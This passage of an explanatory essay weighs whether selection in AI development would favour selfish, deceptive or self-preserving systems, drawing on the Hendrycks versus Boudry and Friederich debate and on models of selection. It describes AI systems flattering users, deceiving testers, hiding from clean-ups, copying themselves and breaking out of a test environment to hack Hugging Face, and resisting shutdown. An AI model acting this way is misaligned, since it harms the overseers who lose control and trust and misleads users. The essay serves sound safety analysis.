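**R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))**

In their example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new best way, with f at 0.6. Everyone else still has f at 0.4, which gives a regret of 0.081, or about 8% less growth per generation. The population can then adapt in three ways:

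- In Darwinian adaptation, both lineages keep their behaviour, and the better one gradually takes over.
- In Lamarckian adaptation, members of the worse lineage also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the example, this closes 10% of the gap to the best behaviour in every generation.
- In agent-directed adaptation, the worse lineage first designs one or more variants of its behaviour. Each closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

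Lo and Zhao simulated each case 200,000 times and measured how long the population took to remove 99% of its initial regret:

| Type of adaptation | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the better lineage starts out rare. With an advantage of about 8% per generation, it needs about 114 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. The model has no mutation, so the population would never adapt if no individual had the right behaviour at the start. The other two methods don't depend on a rare lineage spreading.

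Extra variants help less and less because none can close more than half of the gap. If each variant takes 5% as much computing power as a round of learning, producing five variants per generation uses the least computing power in this example. If a variant could close at most 0.5% of the gap, not searching at all would use the least.

In the long run, Lamarckian adaptation beats Darwinian adaptation only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If learning closes only 1%, the population takes 223 generations to remove 99% of the regret, which is longer than with no learning. This happens because the better lineage loses its growth advantage as the worse one improves, which weakens selection. But the learners start improving at once, and by Lo and Zhao's formulas, they lose only about half as much growth over the whole period as the Darwinian population does.

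Agent-directed adaptation always beats Lamarckian adaptation in this model, but it does not always beat Darwinian adaptation. If a single variant could close at most 5% of the gap and learning closed another 1%, Darwinian adaptation would have the higher long-run rate.

### Fast progress towards the wrong target

The evaluator in this model may also have the wrong target. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator gives higher scores to behaviour closer to 0.5. Search and learning then take the lineage to 0.5 as quickly as they would have taken it to 0.6, and designing more variants gets it there sooner. The lineage's scores are almost perfect, but it keeps losing about 2% of its growth per generation.

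Selection can eventually correct the mistake, because real success still determines which programs reproduce, and the small lineage at 0.6 grows faster. Starting from 1 in 10,000, that lineage would take about 460 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator's target were 0.59, the error would do less harm, but correcting it would take about 44,000 generations.

Harris's model has no such correction, since people's judgments or tests determine how much each program reproduces. A mistake in the evaluation is also a mistake in the fitness function. Many AI systems are closer to this case, because developers choose which versions to build on. Poor results in real use might change those choices, but only if the developers notice the results.

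### What the two models leave out

Lo and Zhao reduce behaviour to a single number and assume that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target. A real designer can also make things worse, and Harris's model allows for this. If many of a parent's designs were harmful, the advantage of agent-directed adaptation would shrink.

Harris's tree gives each program one parent, which rules out merging two models or borrowing code from another lineage. The MathWorks contestants made much of their progress by combining code from many people. If programs could do the same, a lineage's exponent would depend on other lineages' improvements as well as its own designs.

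Both models also fix how good programs are at improving their successors. In Lo and Zhao's model, the share of the gap that learning closes and the reach of each variant stay the same in every generation. Harris lets programs differ in the successors they propose, but not change their proposals in response to the rest of the population. If programs could improve how they make improvements, as in *Hyperagents* (2026), adaptation could speed up in a way that Lo and Zhao's constant rates can't represent.

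Neither model includes programs that cooperate or work against each other, or evaluators who learn from their mistakes. Both models keep the same standard for success in every generation, but people who discovered that a program had deceived them could change the test, and later programs could adapt to the new one.

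## Whether selection would favour selfish AI systems

Harris's result on deception assumes that programs can gain computing power by deceiving people. Researchers disagree about whether competition between real AI systems would reward traits such as deception. The current dispute began in 2023 with an argument by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and it reached the journal PNAS in 2026.

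### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts with Lewontin's conditions and argues that AI systems will meet all three:

- Systems will vary because companies, armies and private users need different things and will adapt general models to their own purposes.
- Later systems will resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a model and modify it, but they also pass on its traits when they reuse its design or training data, or when a new system learns by imitating an old one.
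- Some systems will spread further than others because people adopt and copy the ones that do best.

He then argues that competition between firms and between states will largely decide which systems spread, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. If he is right on both points, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies to delegate more to AI systems. A company might check its AI system's advertisements carefully at first, then stop after months without a correction. Later it might give the system vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire people. Rivals that refused to do the same would fall behind. Companies would also set different limits on their agents. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break the law, so it will do better whenever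 a profitable crime is likely to stay hidden. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because a less careful one can still build the more competitive agent.

Hendrycks takes his evidence about selfishness mostly from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would spread more slowly and disappear. Animals help each other when they are related or can expect help in return, but Hendrycks doubts these conditions would hold between people and much more capable AI systems.

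He also thinks competition has already made AI less safe. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish, which is the part of his argument that critics dispute.

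### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think this reveals little about which traits will evolve. They use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework of Darwinian spaces, which places each evolving population on several scales, so that a process can be Darwinian to different degrees. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but have no source of mutation.

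On several scales, AI development is far from typical biological evolution:

| | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random mutation and mixing of genes | Largely deliberate design |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many lineages, including competitors' |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

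Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. They also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements widely and redesign systems in large steps.

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe some of the same differences as dangers. They warn that AI systems may soon be able to undergo Darwinian evolution in their components, their learning rules and the conditions in which people use them. Such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. They could also borrow components. Stuff, a technology site, compares this to bacteria taking genes from each other, and explains that a language model might work out which function it needed to survive and then find code that provides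 it.

These two views of borrowing and design are compatible. Borrowing and design both make biology a poorer guide to which traits will appear, but they can also make change much faster, as in Lo and Zhao's model. A harmful trait that can move between lineages doesn't need to evolve separately in each one.

### The comparison with domesticated animals

Boudry and Friederich's main example is the dog. Breeders decided which dogs reproduced, and they often killed, or refused to breed, dogs that attacked people. This breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but it produced obedience and low aggression in many breeds.

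They therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses the broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems will evolve, but his prediction of selfishness relies on cases where nobody chose which animals would reproduce. They are right that evolution in the broad sense does not imply selfishness. Predicting the traits of AI systems requires knowing what the people choosing between them want and how well those people can judge what they are getting.

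Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, and claim only that breeding for people's purposes gives no general advantage to systems that seek their own survival and power.

Competition between many breeders could still produce something that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated airlines. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and nobody fully understands how it works. Aircraft crashes are also hard to miss, and customers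 and regulators can punish only the harms that they notice and can trace to a product.

Müller and colleagues object that breeders selected animals for traits that had no effect on human control, such as fur colour or the taste of their milk. They expect developers to select AI systems for intelligence, which could help them deceive people and escape control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess computers have become far better than any human at chess without becoming harder to control. But chess is a weak test because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can write code, send messages and spend money has many more ways to use its abilities against people's wishes.

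The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people can copy and alter a model. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming, because a firm may select for docility while later users select for the ability to hold attention or evade filters. Boudry points out that thousands of independent breeders produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He thinks the varied aims of the people altering models make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. But their aims do not always vary. Developers on Hugging Face tended to change models in the same directions, and a wish for more customers could push many firms the same way.

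Boudry published a shorter version of his essay as a commentary in PNAS, and the journal printed a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on 2 July 2026. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. For example, a system that fails catastrophically in one task out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times in a million tasks.

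Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and knew nothing about genetics. This is true, but each dog could harm only the people and animals near it, and breeders could learn from the first attack. Developers may run millions of copies of one model before anyone sees its rarest failure.

### When control over reproduction fails

Both sides agree that the situation would be different if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. If the competition lasted many generations and the copies varied, they would expect the systems to evolve to seek power and resist being switched off. Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without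 anyone imposing it. Tierra is a small example of an ecosystem scenario, safely confined to one computer.

Müller and colleagues believe that some current research is moving towards an ecosystem and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry disagrees because people chose the benchmarks that decide which of its agents reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to settle such cases. They would check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

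- It can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code last and pass to later versions.
- It has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting itself or merging models.
- Something favours some variants over others, whether a test score, user attention or success at avoiding removal.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

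The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but a fixed rule starts each round of reproduction, and the agents run in isolated environments. By this checklist, Boudry is right that the system is still a form of selective breeding. Much of the difference from natural selection would disappear, though, if the system had access to outside computers and controlled its own copying.

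Müller and colleagues' most general warning is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that a billion copies of a program are spreading and 1,000 of them have a change that helps them hide. Each clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones:

| Clean-ups | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
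|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 125 | 99% |

If the survivors multiplied again, almost all their descendants would be good at hiding. But the comparison with antibiotics holds only if the copies differ in heritable ways. If the billion copies were identical, removing 99.9% of them would select for nothing, and the same method would work just as well the next time.

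Boudry accepts the warning about resistance, but he expects a long contest between feral systems and defenders instead of a catastrophe. He notes that decades of computer viruses have not caused one and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Neither comparison is very reassuring. People wrote nearly all the improvements in computer viruses, so their history is weak evidence about programs that can improve themselves. Parasites need living hosts, whereas a system competing with people for electricity and computers might eventually manage without people. Boudry acknowledges that humans wiped out many large animals, but replies that feral AI systems would face well-behaved AI systems as well as people. That defence works only if the well-behaved systems are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and remain under control.

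The remaining dispute is mostly about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the systems could start an ecosystem. They also think governments should act before the risk is certain, because the damage could include the collapse of society. Boudry considers this precautionary principle one-sided because it can ignore what people lose when a useful technology is delayed, but he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

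Despite this, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues want to go further and put all reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralized human control. That would be hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights, since anyone who has them can copy the model.

### What "selfish" means when people do the copying

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps a system pass on its information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He says that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it takes over a person's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with others, extends the word to AI systems that help people build more intelligent successors if those successors are harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich call an advanced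 system selfish if its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, is one of its unconditional goals. The two definitions give different answers in ordinary cases:

| System | Selfish in Hendrycks's sense? | Selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads by doing good work that harms nobody | No | No |
| Spreads by replacing workers | Often | No |
| Spreads by flattering its users against their interests | Yes | No |
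| Avoids being switched off only so that it can finish a task | Yes, if this helps it persist | No |
| Values its own survival above everything else | Yes, if this helps it persist | Yes |

Hendrycks's definition counts more systems as selfish, but most of them are not the ruthless agents in his worst scenarios. Boudry and Friederich's definition fits those agents better but leaves out systems that could do serious harm. Boudry compares harmful but popular AI products to cigarettes and blames the people who profit from them, not blind evolution. He may be right about who is responsible, but blaming them doesn't make the products less harmful.

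An AI system could also resist control for a reason unrelated to selection. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on, so a system might protect itself without valuing survival. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument out of their paper, and Boudry finds it weak because he thinks current models have no lasting drives and would do nothing unless prompted. In reply, a commenter on Boudry's later essay cites a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The incident is a reason to worry about AI agents because it shows that they can do harm without an evolved drive to survive, but it is not evidence that natural selection made them selfish.

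### Real and apparent usefulness

People usually copy an AI system because they think it is useful, but they can be wrong. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread as effectively by appearing useful as by being useful. People who train a model by rewarding answers they believe to be true also reward false answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, which can teach the model to tell them what they want to hear.

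The Price equation shows when this problem becomes serious. Suppose a system's success rises steadily with the sum of its real usefulness and its misleading appeal, meaning whatever else makes it look useful. Suppose also that the two vary independently and that later versions inherit both. Selection then raises each in proportion to its variance, the square of its typical spread. If systems typically differ by 3 points in real usefulness and 1 point in misleading appeal, real usefulness rises nine times as fast. If the leading systems become so similar that they differ by only 1 point in each, both rise equally fast. Relative to real usefulness, competition among nearly equal products could therefore reward flattery much more than competition between good and bad ones.

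Boudry describes current models as obedient, helpful and even "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic", and presents this as evidence that people have domesticated them. But a sycophantic model flatters its users, so this also supports Hendrycks's point that people can select for something that doesn't help them.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI system would deliberately hide selfish motives from its testers only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This works against stories about scheming, but selection can favour misleading behaviour without any motive. The Avida programs that stopped copying during Ofria's speed test had no goals, and people who choose the most pleasing chatbot could select for flattery in the same way.

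Boudry replies that deception lowers a system's fitness because AI companies retrain models when they find it. This can cancel the advantage of deception even if companies miss most cases. Suppose deceptive systems would otherwise leave 10% more successors than honest ones. If companies found and removed 10% of the deceptive systems in every generation, the advantage would disappear, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. But the deceptive systems that remained would tend to be the hardest to catch, so the same tests might find fewer of them in later generations.

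### What selection acts on

Boudry also doubts that a language model can benefit from deceiving anyone. Genes have something like interests because their effects change how common they are in later generations. He argues that once a company has released a model, how well it deceives people does not affect its future spread. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems trying to survive.

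Drexler's distinction is useful, but it does not support Boudry's claim completely. Suppose that a chatbot's flattery attracts customers and its maker uses the same training method for the next version. The original chatbot gains nothing, and the company may even delete it, but the method that produced the flattery has spread. Selection can act on several things at once:

| What spreads | How it spreads | What competition could favour |
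|---|---|---|
| Weights | People copy and fine-tune them | Traits that make a model easy to build on |
| A product | Customers choose it and keep using it | Real usefulness, flattery or difficulty in switching |
| A firm | It earns money and attracts investment | Speed, low costs or a reputation for safety |
| A design or training method | Other developers reuse it | Performance that is easy to see |

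A successful design can spread even if the product that introduced it does not. One of Hendrycks's own examples is the web browser. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which competes with Google's Chrome but uses the same underlying technology.

Hendrycks's argument often moves between these levels. Competition that rewards firms for spending less on safety testing can make AI more dangerous, but it doesn't follow that the systems will try to preserve themselves. For self-preservation to evolve, it would have to make a system's weights, product line or training method more likely to spread, and later versions would have to inherit it. If a company built each model with a new method, a tendency to resist shutdown in one model might not reach the next.

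Exact copying also limits the argument, because selection can't act among identical copies. Hendrycks counts perfect copying as an advantage of AI systems over people, and it does let a successful model spread quickly. But the number of copies matters less than the number of times someone changes the model and chooses between the results. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime, which would require systems that changed and replaced each other without waiting for people. A firm that released a new version every three months would produce only 40 in a decade.

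Forty rounds could still be enough for a large change. Boudry expects that a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to be programmed directly or evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection. Thousands of generations may be a reasonable estimate for random mutations, but designers can make a large change in one step and may not understand all its effects.

Copying can also preserve good behaviour. A reader commenting on Boudry's first essay points out that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors, and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped AI system that copied itself exactly would keep all its trained habits, good and bad.

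### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

People and AI systems might also become parts of a single unit instead of competing. Biologists call this a major transition in individuality. It happened, for example, when single cells formed multicellular bodies that reproduced as wholes. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to another transition, but they describe the question as speculative.

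Dependence alone would not be enough. According to an earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, people and their AI systems would have to affect each other's fitness, and parents would have to pass the contents of their AI systems to their children. If parents gave each child a copy of an assistant that had learned from the family, and families with better assistants raised more children, selection could act on the family and its assistant together. This selection would be slow, because each round would take a human generation, and it would require assistants to stay different between families. If children started with the newest commercial model instead, selection would have no shared inheritance to act on, even if nobody could live without AI.
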